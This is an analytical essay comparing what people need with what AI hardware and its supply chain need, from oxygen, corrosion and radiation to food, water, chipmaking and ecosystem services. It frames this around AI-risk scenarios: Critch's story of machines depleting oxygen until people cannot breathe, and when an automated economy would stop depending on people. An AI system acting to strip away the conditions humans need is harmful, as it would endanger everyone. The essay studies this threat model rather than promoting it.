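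Microbes release roughly one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen they use, so carbon dioxide should have risen to more than 60,000 parts per million. It never went much above 4,000, and the building's chemical scrubbers accounted for only part of the difference. Jeff Severinghaus and Wally Broecker, geochemists at Columbia University, suspected that the bare concrete inside the building was absorbing carbon dioxide and turning it into calcium carbonate, which trapped the oxygen. They compared samples of concrete from inside and outside the building and found that those from inside had changed much more, and to a greater depth.

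Dempster calculated that a leak of 1 per cent of the air per day would have hidden the whole decline in oxygen. Ordinary houses leak far more than that, so their occupants don't need to consider whether the walls absorb carbon dioxide. The outdoor stock of oxygen is enormous compared with what living things use in a year. An enclosure cut off from that stock has to replace the oxygen people use and remove the carbon dioxide they produce, and its designers have to know how the soil, plants and walls will affect both gases. The 120 pumps in the building's basement and the computers that controlled them did not need oxygen.

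### Project Natick

Oxygen harms computers slightly because it reacts with metals. Copper, for example, develops a thin film of copper oxide, which conducts electricity much less well than copper. This film can weaken or interrupt a signal between a plug and a socket. The reaction is slow in dry air at room temperature, but heat speeds it up, and moisture allows other kinds of corrosion. Manufacturers limit the damage by plating contacts with gold and sealing chips in plastic.

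For Project Natick, Microsoft put 864 servers in a steel cylinder about 12 metres long, filled it with dry nitrogen at normal pressure, and lowered it 36 metres to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands in June 2018. The servers did ordinary computing work and drew 240 kilowatts. Nobody could reach them, so failed servers stayed in place. A crew raised the cylinder in July 2020, and Microsoft reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land.

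The team thinks the improvement came mainly from nitrogen being less corrosive than oxygen and from having no technicians there to bump the parts. But the cylinder also differed from a building on land in other ways. Cold seawater kept the temperature steady, the gas was dry, and the cylinder kept out dust and polluted air. The studies by El-Sayed, Manousakis and their colleagues had already linked temperature swings and humidity to disk faults. Any of these differences could account for much of the improvement, and the published result doesn't isolate the effect of nitrogen. A second cylinder filled with clean, dry air would have been the obvious comparison.

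The size of the effect is also uncertain. Microsoft says the servers it sent for analysis included "a handful" that had failed, and a ratio based on so few failures is imprecise. If there were eight failures, for example, chance alone could easily have made the number five or eleven. Spencer Fowers, one of the researchers, said after the retrieval, "We have to figure out what exactly gives us this benefit." The project's page presents the explanation as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

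Even if nitrogen turns out to explain most of the improvement, an operator would gain nothing by removing oxygen from the Earth's air, because filling a cylinder of that size takes less than 90 kilograms of nitrogen, while the atmosphere contains about a million billion tonnes of oxygen.

Pure nitrogen can knock a person out after one or two breaths and would kill them quickly. At 4 to 6 per cent oxygen, a person falls into a coma in less than 40 seconds. They don't feel that they are choking, because the urge to breathe comes mainly from a build-up of carbon dioxide, which the lungs can still get rid of. The Chemical Safety Board counted 80 deaths from nitrogen in American workplaces between 1992 and 2002. About a tenth of these deaths came from attempts to rescue someone else. In one case, a contractor in an aluminium foundry connected his breathing mask to a nitrogen line with an old paper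 tag marked "air".

### Thin air

People can live at much lower total pressure if the air contains more oxygen. NASA's range for a crew to live in indefinitely is 34.5 to 103 kPa, and the lower limit is about a third of sea-level pressure. At 6.3 kPa no amount of oxygen helps, because water boils at body temperature and the body's fluids begin to turn to vapour. The atmosphere falls to this pressure at an altitude of about 19 kilometres.

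Today's AI hardware has a lower altitude limit than people do. Lenovo allows its GB300 rack to run at up to 1,524 metres, which is lower than Denver and less than a third of the altitude of La Rinconada. The maximum allowed air temperature also falls by 1 °C for every 300 metres of altitude.

Thin air carries away less heat. A fan moves about the same volume of air per minute at any altitude, but each cubic metre of thin air has less mass, so a given amount of heat warms it more. Air passing through a DGX B200 warms by about 16 °C at sea level, but in La Rinconada, where the air is about half as dense, it would warm by about 30 °C if the fans ran at the same speed. The fans could spin faster, up to a limit, but they would use more power.

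Liquid cooling avoids most of this problem. A litre of water carries as much heat in the Andes as on the coast, and water already cools the chips in a GB300 rack. The rack still has a low altitude limit. One likely reason is that it uses fans to cool the parts the water doesn't reach. Another is that thin air insulates less well, so sparks jump more easily between parts at different voltages. Outside the building, a dry cooler would have to move more air to shed the same heat, although mountain air is usually colder, which helps.

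The 1,524-metre ceiling comes from the design of one product, and designers could raise it if customers wanted to put data centres in the high Andes. Computers on satellites run in a vacuum, where their heat flows through solid metal to panels that radiate it into space. The human body cannot be redesigned in this way, so a person in a vacuum needs a pressure suit. The pressure at which body fluids boil is therefore a much stronger kind of limit than the 1,524-metre ceiling.

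### How polluted air corrodes hardware

Sulphur-bearing gases, such as hydrogen sulphide and sulphur dioxide, are the most common cause of corrosion by gas in data centres, according to ASHRAE's *Gaseous and Particulate Contamination Guidelines for Data Centers*. They corrode copper and silver in different ways.

Where copper is exposed on a circuit board, sulphur gases and moisture turn it into copper sulphide. The sulphide can creep across the board until it joins two conductors and causes a short circuit. Some very small components contain silver, which reacts with sulphur gases even in dry air. The silver sulphide takes up more room than the silver did, so it cracks the component open and exposes more metal. Eventually no silver is left at that point, and the circuit breaks.

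Hydrogen sulphide or sulphur dioxide alone does little to copper or silver, but either becomes very corrosive when nitrogen dioxide or ozone is also present. A list of the gases in the air is therefore a poor guide to the damage, so operators measure the corrosion itself. They leave small strips of copper and silver, called coupons, in front of the racks for a month and then send them to a laboratory. The laboratory passes a current through each strip to turn the corroded film back into metal, and calculates the film's thickness from the charge this takes.

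The recommended limits on corrosion are 300 ångströms a month for copper and 200 for silver. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, so at the copper limit the film would take about 200 years to grow as thick as a human hair. ASHRAE's paper gave 300 for both metals, and the industry later tightened the limit for silver. Using both metals helps to find the cause of the corrosion. Humidity strongly affects how fast copper corrodes but has no effect on silver, so if only the copper strip exceeds its limit, drying the air may be enough to fix the problem.

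The evidence for the exact limits is thin. ASHRAE describes an IBM survey of data centres where corrosion had already broken equipment. Most had copper corrosion rates below 100 ångströms a month, well inside the limit, while all had silver corrosion rates above 100. This suggests copper corrosion is a bad predictor of failures. But the survey included no healthy data centres, so it can't show what rate is safe, and ASHRAE asks for a random sample. *Air Corrosivity in U.S. Outdoor-Air-Cooled Data Centers* measured corrosion on coupons at 19 sites in the United States and two in India. It concluded that most American operators needn't worry about corrosive gases, even if they cool their servers with outside air.

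Dust that contains salt can corrode a circuit or let current leak between conductors if the air is humid enough for the dust to absorb water and become wet. The humidity at which this happens depends on the salt. Strong winds can carry sea salt 10 kilometres inland. ASHRAE advises filtering the air and keeping relative humidity below 60 per cent.

### Which pollutants harm people, hardware or both

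Machines do best in places free of anything corrosive, and people would benefit from much of the same cleaning because hydrogen sulphide is poisonous and sulphur dioxide irritates the lungs. Hardware is more sensitive to these gases than people are. A few parts per billion of hydrogen sulphide can corrode metal over months, while workplace limits for people are typically between 1 and 10 parts per million, hundreds of times higher. Salt dust harms both machines and people to some extent. Fine salty particles from burning fuel can lodge in the lungs, but sea salt does people little harm.

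Many more pollutants harm people but not hardware. Carbon monoxide binds to haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, far more tightly than oxygen does, and computers have no haemoglobin. Many pesticides and other organic toxins also disable particular molecules that the body needs, and viruses and most dangerous bacteria need a living body to multiply in. Carbon dioxide makes people drowsy and then unconscious as it rises to several per cent of the air, but it doesn't affect a dry server. NASA sets limits on 58 compounds in the air that astronauts breathe. These examples support Critch and Krueger's human fragility argument, since a body that relies on thousands of different molecules can be poisoned in many ways.

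Zinc whiskers are a rare example of a pollutant that can harm machines but, in the small amounts found in data centres, has no known effect on people. They are hair-thin metal filaments, sometimes 1 or 2 millimetres long, that grow on the zinc coating of some steel floor tiles. When a technician lifts a tile, whiskers can break off, drift into a server and short a circuit. The whiskers come from the data centre's own floor, so replacing the tiles solves the problem.

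A data centre operator has some reason to want cleaner air, but only where the servers take it in and only for pollutants that damage them. Carbon monoxide, for example, could reach a level fatal to people in the server hall without causing any machine to fail. Filtering the air that enters the building is usually much cheaper than cleaning up the air of the surrounding town.

### Radiation

The gray, the unit of radiation dose, equals one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram. Without treatment, about 4 grays to the whole body within a short time kills roughly half of the people exposed, usually within two months. That much energy would warm the body by only about a thousandth of a degree, but radiation kills by breaking molecules, above all DNA. Cells that divide often are the most vulnerable. They include the bone marrow cells that make new blood cells, without which the body can't fight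 infection.

An ordinary commercial chip typically survives a radiation dose of 50 to a few hundred grays, though this varies widely with the design. A dose that would kill half the people in a building would probably leave most of its computers running. Radiation knocks electrons loose in a chip's insulating layers and leaves positive charge trapped there. As the charge builds up, transistors switch at the wrong voltage or leak current, and eventually the chip stops working.

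The human figure, however, is for a dose received more or less at once, while the chip's is closer to a lifetime total. People can survive a larger dose if it is spread over years, because cells repair some of the damage. Even spread over five years, though, 50 grays is 10 grays a year, which would make people gravely ill within months. Natural background radiation is a few thousandths of a gray a year, so neither limit matters in ordinary conditions on Earth.

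Chips still have errors at these tiny doses, because a single particle can change a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. A stray charge of about one femtocoulomb, or some 6,000 electrons, can do this in a modern memory cell. Freeing that many electrons in silicon takes about 22,000 electronvolts, and an alpha particle from a trace of uranium in the chip's packaging carries about 5 million. Neutrons produced by cosmic rays also cause errors when they strike silicon atoms, and they are about ten times as common at 3,000 metres as at sea level.

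The human body tolerates a single radiation hit better than a computer does. It has tens of trillions of cells and can usually repair or replace a damaged one, although in rare cases the damage leads to cancer. In a computer, a hit that flips one bit can crash a program or silently alter a result. Servers therefore use error-correcting memory, which typically stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data. The memory controller uses the check bits to correct any single flipped bit and to detect when two have flipped.

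### Where the ranges overlap

The table compares an unprotected person with standard AI hardware. "Overlap" means conditions that suit both.

| Variable | People | Standard AI hardware | Overlap | Changes that would hurt only one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspired oxygen pressure | About 20 kPa is normal; some live at 10 kPa | Needs none; oxygen slowly corrodes metal | Ordinary air | A large fall hurts only people |
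| Altitude | Permanent settlement up to about 5,100 m | Up to 1,524 m for a GB300 rack | Sea level to 1,524 m | For people adapted to altitude, 1,524 to 5,100 m is a problem only for the rack |
| Sulphur gases | Workplace limits of 1–10 parts per million for hydrogen sulphide | A few parts per billion can corrode metal | Clean air | Low levels over months hurt only hardware; high levels hurt both |
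| Carbon monoxide, high carbon dioxide, many organic toxins, pathogens | Harmful or fatal | Little or no effect | Clean air | An increase hurts only people |
| Zinc whiskers | No known effect in small amounts | Short circuits | Air without whiskers | An increase hurts only hardware |
| Radiation, total dose | About 4 grays at once kills half | Typically fails at 50 to a few hundred grays | Natural background | Roughly 1 to 50 grays hurts mainly people |
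| Radiation, single particles | Rarely matter | Flip bits, most of which error-correcting memory repairs | Natural background | A modest increase causes trouble mainly for hardware |

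## Food and water for people, power and parts for machines

Even in clean, comfortable air, a person needs water within days and food within weeks, and a server needs electricity whenever it runs and new parts every few years. Food gives the body energy and the material to repair itself. A computer gets its energy from a power station and its parts from a long chain of mines and factories, so a fair comparison has to include both supplies.

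### What one person needs each day

NASA (2018) plans for 2.5 kilograms of water, 1.51 kilograms of food and 0.82 kilograms of oxygen a day for a crew member who weighs 82 kilograms and exercises for half an hour a day. About 0.7 kilograms of the food is water, and the remaining dry food, roughly 0.8 kilograms, provides 12.6 megajoules, or about 3,000 kilocalories. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) specifies almost the same amounts, an average of 3,035 kilocalories and at least 2.5 litres of water a day. Smaller or less active people need less.

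A person needs about 300 kilograms of dry food and a little under a tonne of water a year, which would fit in a large van. Producing the food takes far more than that.

Growing a kilogram of wheat takes a tonne or more of water. Nearly all of it evaporates, because the pores that let carbon dioxide into a leaf also let water out. Someone who lived on wheat alone would eat about 0.9 kilograms a day. Growing that much takes around 1,000 litres of water, 400 times what the person drinks in a day. On most farmland this water falls as rain, and the soil has to store it between showers. The soil also holds the minerals that the roots take up. At the world's average yield of about 3.5 tonnes per hectare, growing one person's wheat for a year takes just under a tenth of a hectare, not counting seed, waste or a better diet.

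Wheat pollinates itself, and rice and maize don't need insects either, but most apple trees bear fruit only if an insect brings pollen from another variety. People who lost their pollinators would therefore run short of fruit, nuts and many vegetables before they ran short of calories. Cheese depends on microbes in the cow's stomach, which digest the grass that people can't.

A grain harvest depends on the weather over several months. A late frost, or a few days of extreme heat while the wheat is in flower, can leave much of the crop without grain, and the farmer usually can't plant again until the next season. The world's grain stores hold only a few months' supply. A growing season therefore has to be reasonably predictable as well as warm and wet enough.

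Technology already replaces part of this system. Factories turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, and some greenhouses grow vegetables without soil. Lamps can replace the sun, but they use a lot of power. Suppose lamps turn two-thirds of their electricity into light, a crop stores 5 per cent of the light energy as plant matter, and people can eat half of the plant. Less than 2 per cent of the electricity then becomes food, and the lamps needed to feed one person would draw nearly 9 kilowatts day and night.

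### Life support on the space station

The International Space Station is the best test of how far machines can reduce a person's need for new supplies. According to NASA, each crew member needs about a gallon (3.8 litres) of water a day for drinking, preparing food and washing. Dehumidifiers collect moisture from the crew's breath and sweat. Another unit distils their urine, and a newer one extracts the remaining water from the leftover brine. The station recovered 93 to 94 per cent of its water before the newer unit arrived, and has reached 98 per cent with it. Going from 94 to 98 per cent cuts the loss from each person's daily gallon by two-thirds, from about 0.23 litres to about 0.08.

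The 98 per cent figure comes from a demonstration. NASA's *Environmental Control and Life Support Systems (ECLSS)*, updated in 2025, still gives the current rate as about 90 per cent. Recovery is probably lower in everyday use, because the station loses water whenever a recycling unit is down for maintenance.

Ewert and Stromgren (2019), in *Astronaut Mass Balance for Long Duration Missions*, calculated the whole water budget before the newer unit was in use. By their figures, the recycling system returned 5.33 kilograms of water per person per day, slightly more than the 5.03 kilograms required. It can return more than the crew use because some water arrives from Earth in food and wet wipes, and the body makes about a third of a litre a day when it oxidises food. In practice, leaks, spacewalks and experiments used up the small surplus, and the station still needed deliveries of water.

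The station makes oxygen by passing an electric current through water, which splits it into oxygen and hydrogen. A reactor then combines the hydrogen with carbon dioxide from the crew's breath:

4H₂ + CO₂ → 2H₂O + CH₄

The water goes back into the supply and the methane (CH₄) goes into space, taking half of the hydrogen with it. Each molecule of carbon dioxide reacts with four molecules of hydrogen, but making a molecule of oxygen yields only two, so the reactor runs out of hydrogen with about half the carbon dioxide left over. Ewert and Stromgren calculate that the reactor returns 0.47 kilograms of water per person per day. That water contains about half the oxygen an astronaut breathes, and the rest has to come from other water.

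Machinery supplies most of the crew's water and part of their oxygen, but almost all their food comes from Earth, as do filters, pumps and spare parts. Ewert and Stromgren describe growing food in space as a "nascent technology" and cite a planning figure of 2.39 kilograms of packaged food per person per day, which is about six tonnes a year for a crew of seven. A sealed settlement on the ground could use heavier equipment and wouldn't have to pay for rockets, but it would still have to grow its own food. The crew of Biosphere 2 went hungry when they tried this.

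### From quartz to a chip

Computers don't need food, but they do have to be made. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website about the dangers of advanced AI, points out that people dig giant mines because they want things made of metal, though they don't want to live in the mines. Similarly, an AI with no interest in the physical world would still need matter and energy to make chips and keep them cool.

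An AI chip starts as quartz, a common mineral that consists of silicon and oxygen. Miners blast and crush it, and anyone who breathes the dust for years risks silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. A furnace then heats the quartz with carbon, which takes the oxygen away. The reaction has several stages, but the overall result is:

SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

Producing silicon requires temperatures of up to 2,000 °C and 11 to 13 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram, according to *Emerging Technologies for Decarbonizing Silicon Production* (Hoover, Bell and Rippy, 2024). Each kilogram of silicon also produces two kilograms of carbon monoxide, enough to kill everyone in an ordinary house if it escaped inside.

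The carbon comes from coal, coke (coal baked to drive off its gases), charcoal and woodchips. Charcoal and woodchips supply around 10 to 20 per cent of it and keep the mixture loose enough for gas to pass through, so the first step in making a chip often uses trees. Wood may not be necessary, since coal and coke already supply most of the carbon and some other material could presumably keep the mixture loose. But producers may use more wood to cut their emissions. Hoover and colleagues rate plant-based carbon, combined with carbon capture, as the most mature way to do so. A plant in Paraguay that makes ferrosilicon, an alloy of iron and silicon, uses only charcoal, from eucalyptus trees grown on the site.

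Methods that use no carbon, such as passing a current through quartz in molten salt, have worked only in laboratories. The Norwegian company Elkem is instead trying to recycle the carbon, using hydrogen to turn the furnace gas back into solid carbon. *Pilot-Scale Silicon Production Using SiC as Reduction Material* (Voldsund, Wegge and colleagues, 2026) reports on one part of a two-stage version of this process. In five runs of four or five days each, the researchers replaced up to about 60 per cent of the usual carbon with silicon carbide, which a separate reactor would make from quartz and carbon. The best run recovered 92 per cent of the silicon. If the whole process works at full scale, it could replace coal and wood with hydrogen and electricity.

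Silicon from the furnace is about 98 per cent pure, but a chip needs silicon with roughly one foreign atom in a billion. In the Siemens process, a chemical plant reacts the silicon with hydrogen chloride to make a liquid called trichlorosilane, distils it to remove impurities, and then uses hydrogen to turn its vapour back into solid silicon. The process can take 100 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of silicon. Hydrogen chloride burns the lungs, and trichlorosilane catches fire easily and gives off hydrogen chloride in damp air. The plant then melts the pure silicon at more than 1,400 °C under argon, a gas that doesn't react with it. A machine slowly pulls a single large crystal out of the melt, and saws cut it into wafers.

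A standard wafer is 30 centimetres across and weighs about 130 grams, so the furnace and the Siemens process use roughly 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity per wafer, or more counting the silicon lost in sawing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's AI chips, builds the circuits on the wafer in patterned layers. According to TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*, each layer took between 26 and 41 kilowatt-hours on average from 2021 to 2025. A wafer with 80 layers would take 2,100 to 3,300 kilowatt-hours, well over a hundred times as much as producing its silicon.

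The room where this happens is quite comfortable for people, with air about as warm and humid as an office's and much cleaner. Staff wear hooded suits to protect the wafers from flakes of their skin. The machines and pipes contain dangerous gases. Arsine and phosphine, which add traces of arsenic and phosphorus to the silicon, are extremely poisonous, and silane can burst into flame on contact with air. Gases containing fluorine etch the silicon or clean the equipment. TSMC treats the waste gas in scrubbers kept at 700 to 1,000 °C. Between steps, machines rinse the wafers with ultrapure water, which contains almost no salts, particles or microbes, because a tiny speck can ruin a circuit.

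An assembly plant cuts the wafer into chips and joins each one to stacks of memory. It then solders the result to a circuit board at around 250 °C, often in nitrogen so that the metal doesn't oxidise. Solder fumes irritate the lungs unless fans draw them away. The boards and cables also need copper, tin, gold and plastics, each of which comes from its own mines, smelters or chemical plants.

Almost all the deadly conditions in these steps stay inside furnaces, pipes and sealed chambers, and people work a few metres away. Waste heat and carbon dioxide make up much of what normally gets out, including about five tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of silicon from the furnace. Poisonous gases get out only if the equipment fails or the operator stops treating them.

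### Power and repair

By NASA's figures, an 82-kilogram crew member gives off 12 megajoules of heat a day, an average of 139 watts, and the smallest crew members give off about 104 watts. A GB300 server rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, equal to the body heat of 700 to 1,000 crew members, depending on their size. The chipmaker TSMC used 30,990 gigawatt-hours of energy in 2025, nearly all of it electricity. That averages 3.5 gigawatts, equal to the body heat of about 25 million people.

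The comparison understates the energy needed to supply people, because a body can't run on electricity. If people grew their food under lamps, as in the estimate above, the power for one rack would feed only about eleven of them. People with access to farmland can grow food in sunlight instead, but people in sealed buildings might need lamps.

A data centre can run for some time without spare parts. Microsoft ran servers in a sealed cylinder on the seabed for two years without repairs. But some servers fail every year, and replacing them requires the whole supply chain, starting with quartz mining. A shortage of parts therefore stops a data centre more slowly than a shortage of food kills people. A power cut acts much faster than either, but computers usually restart when the power returns, while people who have starved to death can't be revived.

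### Do machines need oxygen?

A gas-fired power station uses oxygen to generate electricity for chips, although the chips themselves need none. Burning a kilogram of methane releases about 50 megajoules of heat and uses four kilograms of oxygen. If the station turns 60 per cent of that heat into electricity, supplying a 100-kilowatt rack for a day takes about 290 kilograms of methane and 1,150 kilograms of oxygen. About 1,400 people consume that much oxygen in a day. A turbine and a human body get similar amounts of heat from each kilogram of oxygen, because both combine it with carbon and hydrogen.

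Today's gas-fired power would also suffer if oxygen fell far. Methane normally won't burn in air with less than about 12 per cent oxygen, a level at which people at sea level are already seriously ill. The hot, compressed air inside a turbine lowers this limit somewhat. Supplying the turbine with oxygen made by splitting water would be pointless, because each kilogram takes about 6 kilowatt-hours to make and lets the turbine generate only about 2. But an operator can switch to a power source that doesn't burn anything.

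The table lists four of the main uses of oxygen in the production chain and what could replace them.

| Use of oxygen | Substitute | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Burning gas or coal for electricity | Nuclear, hydroelectric, wind and solar power, which together supply about two-fifths of the world's electricity | Solar and wind are often cheaper per unit but need storage or backup |
| Burning the carbon monoxide above a silicon furnace | Capturing the gas and reusing its carbon, which Elkem is developing | Extra hydrogen and electricity; unproven at full scale |
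| Making steel from iron ore, where air burns coke in a blast furnace and pure oxygen then burns off the carbon left in the iron | Electric furnaces that melt scrap, or iron made with hydrogen | Scrap is limited, and iron made with hydrogen usually costs more |
| Growing insulating oxide layers on wafers | Oxygen from split water | About 6 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a small part of a chip factory's power use |

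Machines can therefore do without oxygen in the air, but for now most of the industry that makes and powers them needs it, as people do. Electricity can already be generated and scrap steel recycled on a large scale without it, but making silicon, or steel from ore, without it would take years of building and cost more.

A hundred gigawatts of gas-fired data centres would use about 0.4 billion tonnes of oxygen a year, less than a millionth of what the atmosphere contains. In Critch's story, machines deplete the oxygen until people can't breathe. Burning gas at that rate would take far too long to do this, so it would require a much larger industry or some other process.

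### Water for cooling and water for drinking

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) distinguishes between the water a data centre takes in and the water it consumes, which is the part it doesn't return to a sewer, a river or anywhere else. Most of the consumed water has usually evaporated. Mistaking intake for consumption can make a site seem to consume much more water than it does.

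Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, whether in a cooling tower or on human skin. A tower that removed all the heat from a one-megawatt data centre by evaporation would therefore use about 36 tonnes of water a day. Business Today reports NVIDIA's figure for conventional cooling towers as 2.6 million gallons per megawatt a year, or about 27 tonnes a day. At that rate, a 100-kilowatt rack uses 2.7 tonnes a day, which is enough drinking water for about 1,100 people or enough to grow wheat for about three.

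Dry coolers, which work better with 45 °C coolant, can cut this water use to nearly nothing, and NVIDIA claims that they do so in favourable climates. Masanet points out that a closed loop still needs water to fill it at the start. Dry cooling may also shift some of the water use to power generation. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) notes that it raises electricity use, and that generating electricity takes water. Many power stations cool their steam by evaporating water, and reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose water to the air. Solar panels and wind turbines use very little.

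National totals are much less certain than these figures for single sites. Masanet reviewed 31 studies and found that differences in their methods could change an estimate for the United States by a factor of about 24. Many companies don't publish their water use, and analysts disagree about how much of a reservoir's evaporation to attribute to electricity generation.

Chip factories use water mainly for rinsing and cooling. TSMC has recently taken in roughly 100 million cubic metres a year, about as much as 110 million people drink. Rinsing a wafer dirties the water but doesn't use it up, so a factory can clean and reuse much of it. TSMC says that reclaimed water replaced 18 per cent of the supply at its Taiwan factories in 2025, and it is building a water reclamation plant in Arizona.

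None of these uses requires a source of drinkable water. Cooling towers can run on treated sewage, and many coastal power stations use seawater. Operators have to keep salt from corroding the pipes, minerals from leaving scale, and microbes from growing into slime. But arsenic or pesticide at concentrations that would poison people would have little effect on a cooling tower. A chip factory needs water far purer than drinking water, but it purifies its own supply, so it can start with water that is unsafe to drink. Dirtier water costs more to purify, which gives the factory's owners some reason to prefer a clean river, though perhaps not enough to pay for cleaning up a polluted one.

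People can purify their drinking water too, and doing so takes little energy. Removing the salt from a cubic metre of seawater takes about 3 or 4 kilowatt-hours, so a person's drinking water for a day takes about a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour. Purifying water for crops is much harder, because desalinating the 1,000 litres needed to grow a day's wheat would take about as much energy as the wheat contains. A machine economy that polluted or diverted fresh water would therefore harm people mostly through their crops, and water filters in every home wouldn't solve the problem.

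### The people in the production chain

At present, the production chain needs everything that its workers need. Voldsund and colleagues describe a silicon furnace designed so that people can work at it comfortably. Its crew tapped the liquid silicon every 60 to 75 minutes, and in between they stirred the mixture and added more two or three times. Masanet lists kitchens, toilets and drinking fountains among the five main uses of water at a data centre. A mine without breathable air or a chip factory whose workers could not buy food would soon stop, even though these shortages would not damage the ore or the chips.

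This dependence is small in energy terms. TSMC has more than 80,000 employees, and at 139 watts each their bodies give off about 11 megawatts, 0.3 per cent of the company's energy use. But the factories can't run without them, and they depend on doctors, farmers, builders and the teachers of the next generation of engineers, so a chip depends on many times more people than its makers employ.

Automation removes machines' dependence on human workers one job at a time. Overhead carriers already move wafers around chip factories, and driverless lorries haul ore at some Australian mines. Routine operation of a plant is probably easier to automate than construction, repairs or accident response, because it is more predictable. Robots might therefore run a furnace while people still repair the robots, and later repair each other while people still make some of their parts.

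The chain needs less food and water with each job that disappears. If it cut its workforce from a million people to ten thousand, the land needed to grow the workers' wheat, at a tenth of a hectare each, would shrink from 100,000 hectares to 1,000, or ten square kilometres. Each remaining worker would still need the same oxygen, clean water and moderate temperature, but their employer could supply these in sealed buildings. The chain could therefore stop depending on a healthy planet well before it stopped depending on people.

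The chain stops needing food and drinkable water once it no longer depends on any human workers. It may be hard to know when that has happened, because a rare breakdown could still require a person to think of a repair that no robot has tried. An operator who wasn't sure would have a reason to keep some skilled people available, along with everything needed to feed them.

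## Which ecosystem services an automated economy would use

Without human workers to feed, the production chain would use only the ecosystem services that its own equipment and materials need. It would still need several, because it takes water from rivers, stands on soil and has to withstand storms.

### How economists classify and value ecosystem services

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a 2005 United Nations study, sorted ecosystem services into four groups. Provisioning services supply goods such as food, timber and fresh water. Regulating services, such as flood control, keep conditions steady. Cultural services are benefits such as recreation and religious meaning. Supporting services, such as soil formation, make the others possible.

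The supporting group made double counting a problem for accountants. The value of an apple harvest already includes the contribution of soil and bees, so adding the value of soil formation and pollination to it counts the same benefit twice. The current UN accounting system has only three groups: provisioning, "regulating and maintenance", and cultural. It also separates final services, which people or firms use directly, from intermediate ones, which only feed into another service. Wilson and Postel-Vinay (2025), in *ENCORE Insights Country Dashboard Methodology*, list 25 services from this system but leave water supply out of their totals because water purification and river flow already cover it.

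Metal ores are not an ecosystem service, because a copper deposit would still be there if nothing on Earth were alive. The campaign group Business for Nature does include metals and minerals among the things the technology sector takes from nature.

Economists value timber at its selling price. A marsh has no such price, so they estimate the flood damage it prevents or the cost of a wall that would do the same job. For a beach, they count what visitors spend to get there, or ask people what they would pay to keep it.

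In the best-known estimate of the global total, Robert Costanza and colleagues valued 17 ecosystem services at $33 trillion a year in 1997, within a range of $16 trillion to $54 trillion. They put the world's economic output at the time at about $18 trillion. They multiplied values per hectare from studies of particular forests, reefs and wetlands by the worldwide area of each type of ecosystem.

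The main objection to Costanza's total, which the economist Michael Toman called "a serious underestimate of infinity", is that a value for one hectare holds only while there are plenty of others. A town that loses one of its ten marshes may need a slightly higher flood wall, but if the world lost all its ecosystems, there would be no food, and no payment could make up for that.

These prices depend on human buyers, which is a further problem for an automated economy. Pollination is valuable because people buy fruit. If nobody bought fruit, the price of pollination would fall to zero, even though bees would be doing the same work.

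### A test with two questions

A simpler test avoids prices that depend on people. For each service, the criteria are whether any step of the production chain uses it and, if so, whether a substitute is cheaper than maintaining the service.

If production doesn't use an ecosystem service, it gives no one a reason to maintain that service. If production uses the service but a substitute would be cheaper, the reason to maintain it lasts only until someone builds the substitute. A service that is both useful to production and costly to replace is worth maintaining, at least for the economy as a whole, though each firm may still leave others to pay for it.

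The cost of maintaining an ecosystem includes what its land could earn in other uses. In the 1990s, New York City chose to protect the Catskill hills, where its drinking water comes from, for about $1.5 billion instead of building a filtration plant for an estimated $6 billion to $8 billion. If the hills had been worth $10 billion as a site for solar panels, the plant would have been the better buy. Machines that bid up the price of land would therefore make ecosystems more expensive to maintain everywhere, even those whose services the machines use.

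### What the ENCORE ratings show

ENCORE is a database of how much each industry depends on each ecosystem service. Two UN bodies and the environmental organisation Global Canopy launched it in 2018, mainly for banks and investors. For the current version, described in *ENCORE*, Bekker, Arriaga and colleagues reviewed more than 1,600 sources, consulted 78 industry experts and rated how much 271 economic activities depend on 25 services, from very low to very high.

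Wilson and Postel-Vinay explain that each rating combines how badly an activity would suffer if the service failed with how much it would cost an average company to adapt. These criteria are close to the two questions above, but the raters did not compare the cost of adapting with the cost of upkeep. A treatment plant could strain a company's finances, leading to a high rating, and still cost less than restoring the river.

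Some of the ratings in the table are numbers from 0 (no link) to 5 (very high). These come from *The EU economy's dependency on nature*, a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service.

| Service | Copper mining | Gas power | Hydropower | Solar power | Computer services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollination, soil quality, pest and disease control, genetic material, nursery habitats, all cultural services | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
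| Biomass (timber, crops, fish) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water purification | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| River flow | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Flood control | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Storm protection | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Soil and sediment retention | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Global climate regulation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Rainfall patterns | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Readers can compare the ratings along a row, between industries, but Wilson and Postel-Vinay warn against comparing one service with another. Some of the ratings look odd. Hydropower gets 0 for rainfall patterns, although rain fills the reservoirs. Wheat pollinates itself, but the Joint Research Centre gives it a 4 for pollination, probably because the UN's list of industries puts it in the same class as beans and oilseeds. About four-fifths of ENCORE's dependence ratings rest on expert judgement alone. The Joint Research Centre found that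 the share of the EU economy that was highly dependent on nature ranged from 19 to 36 per cent, depending on the version of ENCORE and other assumptions.

"Computer services" is a poor match for data centres because it includes software firms that need little more than an office. Its row has only a 3 for water supply. But Ho reports in *TNFD case study warns of rising water stress faced by data centres* that a case study by the Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures (TNFD), which advises companies on reporting, describes data centres as "very highly dependent on water supply".

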